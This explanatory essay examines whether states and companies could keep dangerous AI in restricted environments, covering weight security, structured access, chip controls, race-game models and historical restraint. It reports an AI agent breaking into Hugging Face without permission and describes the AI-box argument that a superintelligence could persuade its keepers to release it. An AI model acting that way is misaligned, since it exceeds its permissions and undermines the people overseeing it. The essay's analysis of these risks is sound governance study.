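# Could humanity agree to keep dangerous AI in restricted environments?

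## What would be locked up, and who would have to agree

Proposals to restrict dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) would keep the most capable models in restricted environments, which are facilities or services where only approved people can use a model, for approved purposes and under supervision. People could use a capable model to do large-scale harm, such as designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid, or a model could act against the wishes of the people running it. Milder versions of both dangers appeared in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it as a weapon, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July, its rival OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts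 AI models for others. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists that break-in beside similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for limits on AI. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field.) Yet the essay in which Amodei proposed this power also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.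 A restricted environment falls between a ban and open release, since development continues but only a minority of people can use the AI.

### How a model comes to exist

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a computer sets these numbers by having the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, comparing the prediction with the actual next word, and shifting the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Containment for AI* (2024) that leading models went from millions of parameters to trillions within a few years.

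Inference means running a finished model. Someone types a question, and the computer passes it through the weights and returns an answer, one fragment of a word at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can do this at home. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about using Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. This model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is open-weight, so anyone may download it. Its 27 billion parameters are the whole product of its training, and at two bytes each they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

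The remaining ingredient is compute, meaning the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one word-fragment. For Willison's model that is some 54 billion operations, which a good laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Training needs about six operations per parameter for every fragment of text. If Alibaba used ten trillion fragments, a round figure for illustration, the total would be 6 × 27 billion × 10 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A laptop performing ten trillion operations a second would need around five thousand years, which is why developers train in large data centres. The biggest models need a rack of specialised chips even for inference, so a thief could not run one on a laptop. Still,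 running a copy of a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability so far) takes far less hardware than making one.

### Four things to lock

A restriction can apply to a finished model's weights, use of the model, the compute for training another, or the research knowledge behind it.

Locking up a model's weights means guarding a file. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Many other restrictions depend on keeping the file secure, because anyone who stole it could train the model a little further, remove its safeguards, and run it unsupervised.

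A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and choose who may use the model, which specialists call structured access. In June 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien reported. But a rival can copy some of a model's capability without its weights by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of holding more than sixteen million conversations with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Gordon Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

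American export policy already restricts access to compute. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the best chip Chinese buyers can get under a US licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. Washington's aim is to stay ahead of China, which differs from the aim of a joint restriction, but the mechanism would be much the same.

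Research knowledge is probably the hardest of the four to restrict. It consists largely of methods for getting more capability out of the same compute, and it is spread across papers, code and people's heads. Most of the examples here are proposals. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list securing algorithmic secrets, banning particular lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers, and even tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and they acknowledge that such measures would greatly extend government authority. They go this far because the restrictions depend on each other. If methods keep improving, a developer needs fewer chips for the same result, and eventually unmonitored chips are enough. They hope that ordinary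 home computers could stay outside the rules, but only if powerful models have not already spread and the methods have not become too efficient.

Barnett and colleagues also give what they describe as preliminary estimates of how ready each tool is. Structured access and limits on open release face no technical hurdle. Securing weights and algorithmic secrets still needs significant effort. Models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes would make a leak less serious, but neither idea has a working prototype. So the measures that are easy and ready all have to be in place before a leak. Once weights or key methods are public, a government that wants to prevent their use has to control every machine that could run them.

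### From the sealed box to the containment problem

The older form of the question was whether a developer could build a single highly intelligent AI and seal it off until everyone was satisfied that it was safe. In a 2002 page on what he called the AI-Box experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea as sealed hardware with one channel of communication to the original programmers. He thought it would fail because a mind much better than the programmers' could talk them into letting it out. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts a similar doubt from the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who remarked in 1993 that an AI thinking millions of times faster than its keepers could give them helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. One later suggestion was to let the machine answer only yes or no.

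A box that works still holds only one developer's system. A second developer can open its own box, for money or by mistake, or train an equally capable model without building a box. WPXI reported Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining how much a six-week delay would hurt his own company, so he had some reason to make the gap sound small. But even if the gaps were twice as long, a flawless box at the leading company would give everyone else a year or two at most before another developer had an equally capable model. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* makes the objection more generally, arguing that even a foolproof method of control would need worldwide enforcement, against the military interests of states and the commercial interests of firms.

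That larger problem is the subject of Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether engineers are still working on them or the public already uses them. The containment problem is that inventors soon lose control over what happens to their inventions. Thomas Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and he was horrified that most people wanted music. Useful technologies also get cheaper and multiply. Suleyman notes that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about a thousand presses fifty years later, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern.

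Suleyman wrote in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible" and yet "must be possible". The second claim expresses a need and doesn't show that containment can be achieved. He offers more useful questions for judging how hard a given technology is to contain: does it have one purpose or many, is it software or hardware, is its price falling, can it operate without oversight, and does it give a state a large strategic advantage? AI looks hard to contain on all of these. It looks easier to contain on his question about bottlenecks, since advanced chips require machines, materials and knowledge that few places have, though he expects that to help only in the near term.

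In 2023, Suleyman used "containment" to mean guardrails at many levels, from engineering to treaties, that would leave a society able to refuse a technology if it had to. Restricted environments would be one part of that. In September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, he also used the word more narrowly, calling for limits on a system's autonomy and the tools it can reach. A single company can set those limits on its own system, but it can't put the broader guardrails in place without other parties.

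### Whose agreement matters

How many parties have to agree depends on the restriction. Frontier developers are the few companies or state bodies able to train a frontier model. Goldstein names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as the core of a possible industry coalition. Each holds its own weights, decides who can use its models, and employs people who know unpublished methods. A developer can therefore lock up nearly everything related to its own models without anyone else's agreement, but it has no control over another company's models.

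The United States has legal power over those firms and over the export of the chips they all want. China has power over developers who Amodei estimates are less than a year behind, and it is building its own chip industry. How capable that industry is remains disputed. Defending US chip policy, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms are ordering few H200s while they build their own chips, and that they are "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. Washington and its allies can hold down China's compute for a good while if he is right, but otherwise locking up compute requires China's consent. Consent from Chinese civilian firms might not be enough, either. Suleyman wrote in 2023 that Western defence officials saw two tracks in Chinese policy, a regulated civilian one and a military-industrial one with no meaningful barriers.

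Countries that make chips can block training even if they own no frontier models. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits on them. Barnett and colleagues count only dozens of highly advanced chip factories worldwide. They suggest that, as a last resort, someone might stop the production of new AI chips without a general agreement, so very few parties would need to agree. This would not affect the chips already in data centres.

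Publishers of open-weight models cannot reverse the decision to release a model. OpenAI can end a customer's access tomorrow, but Alibaba cannot take Qwen back from Willison's laptop. An agreement that leaves such publishers out would no longer keep dangerous capabilities restricted once one of them caught up with the restricted models. Goldstein otherwise puts his hopes in the big American companies, but he says any coalition must also include the makers of open models.

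### A company's choice, a state's order, an agreement between states

In 2026, several restrictions on AI came from companies and one from a government. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A company that restrains itself can act quickly and knows its own model better than any regulator does, but it can also reverse its decision at any time, and its rivals have no obligation to follow it.

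A government can force a company to restrict access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In that statement Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute, complained that the order rested on a minor weakness and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government. If so, the order removed two products but left the capability on the market. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Bove, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), described the outcome as a fragile truce.

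No agreement between states restricts frontier models. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold talks. In November, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains this. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Even if it were put in writing, the understanding would govern only how militaries use AI and would not lock up weights, chips or research.

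OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the autumn of 2026, but each remained free to resume alone, so this fell short of a collective decision. For a joint decision to hold, the parties able to make or publish dangerous models, or those who control the chips for them, have to accept the same limit. It has to be definite enough for an outsider to tell when someone has broken it. The parties then have to keep to it when doing so becomes difficult, for instance when a rival seems to be gaining or a new government takes office. The limit also has to last. The June order stood for eighteen days, and Anthropic's delay is six weeks with an option to extend. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, calls for a treaty that would prevent superintelligence for two decades.

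## Why each party is tempted to break the restriction

Under a restriction on dangerous AI, each party gives up something valuable on the understanding that the others will do the same. Whether the restriction lasts depends partly on what a party could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out. It leaves out a lot that influences real governments, such as elections and pride, but it shows which beliefs would lead a self-interested party to cheat.

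### A game between two states

Suppose two states can each build a dangerous AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it dominates the other and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both build, neither dominates and each gets 2. The numbers are only illustrative.

If there were no danger of disaster, each state would do better by building, whatever the other did. It would get 5 instead of 3 if the other held back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other built. So both build and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

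Suppose that if either state builds, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with −20 instead of the payoffs above. A lone builder can then expect 5 × (1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p. The state that held back can expect −20p, because the disaster hits it too. If both build, each can expect 2 − 22p.

| What a state can expect | No risk | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
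| It builds alone | 5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other builds | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Both build | 2 | 0.9 | −2.4 |

At a 5% risk, building alone still beats holding back together, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The two payoffs are equal when 5 − 25p = 3, or p = 0.08. Above an 8% risk, a state that trusts the other to hold back should hold back too.

A state that expects the other to build should still build. At p = 0.2, it gets −2.4 by joining in and −4 by staying out. The other state has already put everyone in danger, so staying out only gives up a share of the prize. Building is therefore the better response for any p below 1. Above 8%, then, the game has two equilibria: both states hold back, or both build. In each, neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

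Trust determines which of these they end up in, and when the danger is modest, a little suspicion is enough to break the restriction. At p = 0.1, a state that holds back gains 0.5 compared with building if the other also holds back (3 against 2.5), but loses 1.8 if the other builds (−2 against −0.2). It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is less than about 22% likely to build. At p = 0.2, that threshold rises to 65%.

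This matters because it is unclear whether both sides are racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which is odd behaviour for a state set on winning. They wrote in October 2026, before the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules again. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. In the game, believing that story raises each state's estimate that the other will build, and at p = 0.1 the estimate doesn't have to rise very far.

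So far the risk has been the same with one builder as with two. But two projects that can fail separately are more dangerous than one, so the risk might be 0.1 with one builder and 0.2 with two. If the other state holds back, a state then gets 2.5 from building and 3 from holding back. If the other state builds, it gets −2.4 from building and −2 from holding back. Holding back is now best in both cases, so the restriction no longer depends on trust. This result requires the second project to add at least about eight percentage points of risk. It might add much less if both states used similar methods and their models would fail for the same reasons, and the game would then have two equilibria again.

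### When states disagree about the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger would make states want a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one would be suicide. In their view, a government that understood this would sign a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own people's lives.

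Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that p is close to 1, and if so, the game supports their argument. At p = 0.95, a state that builds alone has an expected payoff of −18.75. A state should hold back unless it is more than 99% sure that the other will build, and even then it has almost nothing to gain by building too. They accept that things look different to a government that sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they say some state might be reckless enough to try that. But 5% is below the game's 8% threshold, so building would be the better option for a state looking only at its own payoffs, even if it wasn't reckless.

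A payoff of −20 is probably far too mild for the death of everyone. At −200, the highest risk at which a state would build alone falls from 8% to about 1%. But the prize might also be larger. If the disaster stays at −20 and a state values sole possession of the AI at 10 instead of 5, it would build alone at any risk up to 23%. The 8% threshold depends on the payoffs chosen, and a government with other values would have a different one.

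Disagreement about p threatens the restriction more than the exact position of the line does. Suppose one government believes p is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.05. The optimistic government builds regardless. The pessimistic one would have preferred to keep the restriction, but it now expects −6 if it holds back and −4.6 if it builds, so it builds too. If its own project would add a lot to the risk, it holds back instead, but it still faces the danger the optimist creates. In either case, one optimistic government is enough to break the restriction, unless the others can change what that government stands to gain or lose.

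Specialists disagree about how great the risk is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, and most did not. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Governments can reasonably disagree as much as specialists do, and a government that wants to build such AI has a motive to prefer the low estimates.

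Yudkowsky and Soares mention that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never fired one at an enemy, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. This suggests that even a rogue state avoids destroying itself, but North Korea still built the weapons. A state can own a nuclear weapon for decades and benefit from the threat alone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe that building superintelligence would itself kill everyone. So the example suggests restraint only from governments that already share this belief, and they admit that it is an open question whether world leaders will come to share it.

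Even states that agree on a high p may still build. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Suppose the game reflects that fear, so that a state that holds back while the other builds gets −10 instead of 0 when no disaster happens. At p = 0.2, the level of suspicion that justifies building then drops from 65% to 24%. In the more hopeful version, where a second builder doubles the risk from 0.1 to 0.2, holding back is no longer the better choice against a builder, since it gives −11 and building gives −2.4. So if each state fears the other's victory even half as much as it fears a disaster, knowing about the danger will not by itself keep them both from building.

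### How much safety a racing developer gives up

In the two-state game, a party chooses only whether to build. Developers also choose how carefully to build, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

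A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team gains little by cutting corners when the maximum capability is high, because skill mostly decides the race, but cutting corners can easily decide the winner when the maximum is low.

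Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d divided by the maximum capability, and each extra win is worth its safety level times its enmity. Against this, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by d. The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

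safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety of 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.2 and run an 80% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

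| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities, which lets teams tell when the race is close. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk, because a more careful leader would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake.

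Neither result always holds. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. Lowering enmity never raises the risk in the model, and halving it cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%.

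The model is crude. It assumes that a team knows exactly how much danger each precaution removes, that there is a single race with a single winner, and that nobody can make an agreement. Its percentages are not forecasts, but the link between the size of a leader's lead and how safely it acts seems relevant to AI in 2026. Developers publish their models' test scores, so rivals know roughly how they compare, and if Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the leader has little time for precautions.

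People who oppose restraint can use the same link. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard because it could then "cash in" some of a healthy lead for extra safety work when it mattered most. In the model, a bigger lead does increase safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he takes for granted that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. The model supports their caution in one respect, because a team in it can widen its lead only by giving up safety.

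### Which kinds of agreement survive these temptations

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses the same distinction between games to consider what form of governance suits each. If the parties mainly need to coordinate, as countries do over aviation standards, professional norms and shared technical rules can be largely sufficient, because nobody gains much by breaking them. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to reward compliance and punish cheating. The paper argues that AI will probably look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because commercial advances in AI quickly become military ones and economic growth adds to a state's power.

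They conclude that companies and professional bodies can't maintain such a restriction on their own. A researcher may care about colleagues' disapproval, but it is a weak deterrent when breaking the restriction could bring a fortune or shift the balance of power. National rules work better, at least for how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America doesn't, France loses little. Rules on development are harder to sustain, because a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't, and governments often exempt their own defence work.

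That leaves arrangements between states, or dominance by one of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a club modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible option. A few powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the countries that go without. Leading states would give up little by joining, and an outsider that cheated would change little, since the tenth country to get a nuclear weapon alters the balance of power far less than the first did. But the club would not stop its members from racing each other, so it is enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as the technology matures. That happened with nuclear weapons, because a state that can already retaliate gains little from one more warhead, but nobody knows whether it will happen with AI.

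Verifiable limits on development would address a race between the leaders, but the three found no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They also warn that a cap holds competitors close together, so if it failed, several might be on the brink of a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat or drop precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this concern, since the leader in its model is most reckless when the second team is close behind. Checking compliance also requires the parties to know a good deal about each other's capabilities, and in that model such knowledge usually makes a race worse once it starts.

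Their other option for a joint arrangement is an international monopoly, a single body that controls the chips or other essentials. It would need less intrusive monitoring, but a state that captured it would gain enormous power. The three say it is too early to tell which form would work best. They think limits are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will win the race, because a state that expects to lose will accept rules that a confident leader would refuse.

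Any of these arrangements would normally rely on the threat of retaliation. Two states that face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can escape it if each keeps to the agreement only as long as the other does. With the risk-free payoffs from the two-state game, a state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 once, but then both sides build and it gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. So a state that expects more than two further rounds does better by complying. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that AI might not allow any further rounds, because a single breach could give the cheating state such an advantage that the other can no longer retaliate. If a state believes this, the prospect of future cooperation won't restrain it, and it has reason to suspect that its rival has reached the same conclusion.

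### One mistaken release is enough

Everyone in these games wants to come out ahead, but a group can go wrong even if all its members care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on an honest judgement of whether it would do good. The step then happens more often than it should, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

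Suppose that n developers each hold a dangerous model, and that each has a probability e of wrongly concluding that its model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers it is 64%. To bring the figure for ten developers down to 5%, each developer's chance of error would have to be about one in two hundred.

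Developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will often be wrong together. If they always were, the chance of at least one mistake would stay at 5% however many developers there were. But assuming 5% for every developer understates the risk from careless ones. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these projects will never come near the frontier, but a restriction has to hold against the least cautious developer that does, and the average chance of a mistake is a poor guide to that developer's.

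The obvious remedy is for developers to consider each other's judgement before acting, which is roughly what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg mean by a principle of conformity. Suppose ten developers decided by majority vote, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their errors really were independent, the chance of six or more making that mistake would be about three in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would make bad releases even less likely, but it would also block more good ones. If each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful model, someone would block it 40% of the time.

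*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up that side of the argument and points out that history does not clearly support the principle, as the original paper admits. People who went ahead against general opinion have often turned out to be right. For AI, much depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A group that wrongly blocks a model can approve it later, but an open-weight release is irreversible. The case for requiring other people's agreement is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases than for models that stay on a company's own servers.

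### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the two-state game, both sides know what counts as building the dangerous AI. But in practice, developers make a long series of gradually more capable models, and nobody can say which will be the first to cause a disaster. Climate negotiators have a similar problem, since nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off an abrupt change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of uncertainty with games played for real money.

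The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran one of these experiments, which *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes. Groups of ten players had to buy enough poker chips between them to prevent a catastrophe. Each player had €20 in savings and €11 to spend on chips, up to ten at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

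Ten groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, and eight of them reached it. Forty other groups knew only the range from which the experimenters would randomly draw the threshold. When the range was 145 to 155, four groups in ten avoided the catastrophe. When it was 140 to 160, 135 to 165 or 100 to 200, no group did.

The payoffs explain much of this pattern. If a group is about to reach a known threshold exactly, a player who keeps back one €1 chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one in a hundred. That reduction is worth about 15 cents to the buyer, and every chip also pays back 5 cents, so the chip is worth far less than its €1 price. With a range of 140 to 160, the chip is worth about 80 cents, which is still too little. With a range of 145 to 155, it is worth over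 €1.40, so buying it makes sense if the others also buy enough. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes the general point that a coordination game reverts to a prisoner's dilemma when the players don't know where the threshold is.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players had only one chance and could not learn anything that would reduce their uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore tested whether a warning halfway through would help. They put 240 people into groups of six, gave each person $40, and let them pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group's total ended below a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either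 to $84–156 or to $108–132. Learning the wider range did not bring about cooperation, but learning the narrower one increased it and made catastrophe less frequent, though not reliably.

These results are discouraging for AI, because its uncertainty is at least as bad as the widest ranges. Experts disagree about how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe, how to measure that capability, and whether any such threshold exists. The incidents of 2026 may count as warnings, but imprecise ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people learned that current models can do serious damage without permission, but not how much further developers could go before the damage became catastrophic.

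These results may not carry over to an agreement on AI. The players were strangers risking a few euros or dollars, with no reputation to protect and no way to punish each other, and there were only ten groups in each condition. The United States and China have far more at stake and will have to deal with each other for decades. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that players contribute more when they know there is a threshold but not where it is than when there is no threshold, so even vague warnings about catastrophic AI may lead to some restraint.

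AI is harder than the games in one respect, because a state that holds back cannot cancel out another state's decision to build. In the games, a generous player could make up for a stingy one by buying extra chips.

Negotiators could agree on a definite line, such as a fixed amount of training compute well below where they expect the danger to start. That would settle what counts as a breach, but developers would still be tempted to cross the line. A developer slightly over it could reasonably think the extra step was very unlikely to be fatal, just as one more chip seemed to make hardly any difference when the threshold was uncertain. For the line to work as the known threshold did in the laboratory, crossing it would have to bring a large and certain loss, which the parties would have to impose themselves.

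## How societies have agreed to hold back a technology

Parties have to agree to hold back a technology before anyone can punish a breach. Scientists or governments have decided to leave some technologies alone, although many others went ahead despite people's worries. The cases of restraint suggest what a decision about AI would need.

### How often it has happened

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected cases of technological restraint. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, and also covers long delays. In a forum comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

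The causes vary widely, and some of the delays were not decisions. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, invented in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are closer to what a restriction on AI would require. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, dropped a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

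In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that any list of technologies that societies have held back is too short, because people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while cancelled projects get little attention or leave no public record. He thinks states cancelled a few of these projects because of concern about risk, a treaty commitment or public pressure, although people who find such a case can easily assume that the technology would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have rushed to build it. He considers the record of restraint imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

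The opposite mistake, counting every unbuilt technology as an example of restraint, is at least as easy to make, because people also don't build things that are useless, unprofitable or already obsolete. Maas attributes the decline of early American electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time stored very little energy, which probably explains more of the decline. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too costly. Those cases are weak evidence about whether people can hold back a technology that works and is profitable.

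The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three candidates. Cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even research into it. Safety oversight has raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. Nobody deliberately infected volunteers to test a covid vaccine until several vaccines had won approval, although such trials might have saved more than a month.

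Even these are doubtful examples, as AI Impacts admits, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public. It is unclear whether any one company or government gave up much. An AI developer can charge for what its models do, so it has a more direct incentive not to hold back.

We can't calculate a success rate from such a list unless we know how many tempting technologies there have been in total. We come closest to being able to calculate one for nuclear weapons. Maas counts between 31 and 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) counts ten states that acquired the bomb. If the two counts cover the same states, between two thirds and three quarters of the programmes did not lead to a bomb. That is a good record for a weapon of obvious value.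 President Kennedy had feared there would be as many as 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that became a rulebook

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to insert genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how this alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry a cancer-causing gene through the population. Pollack contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

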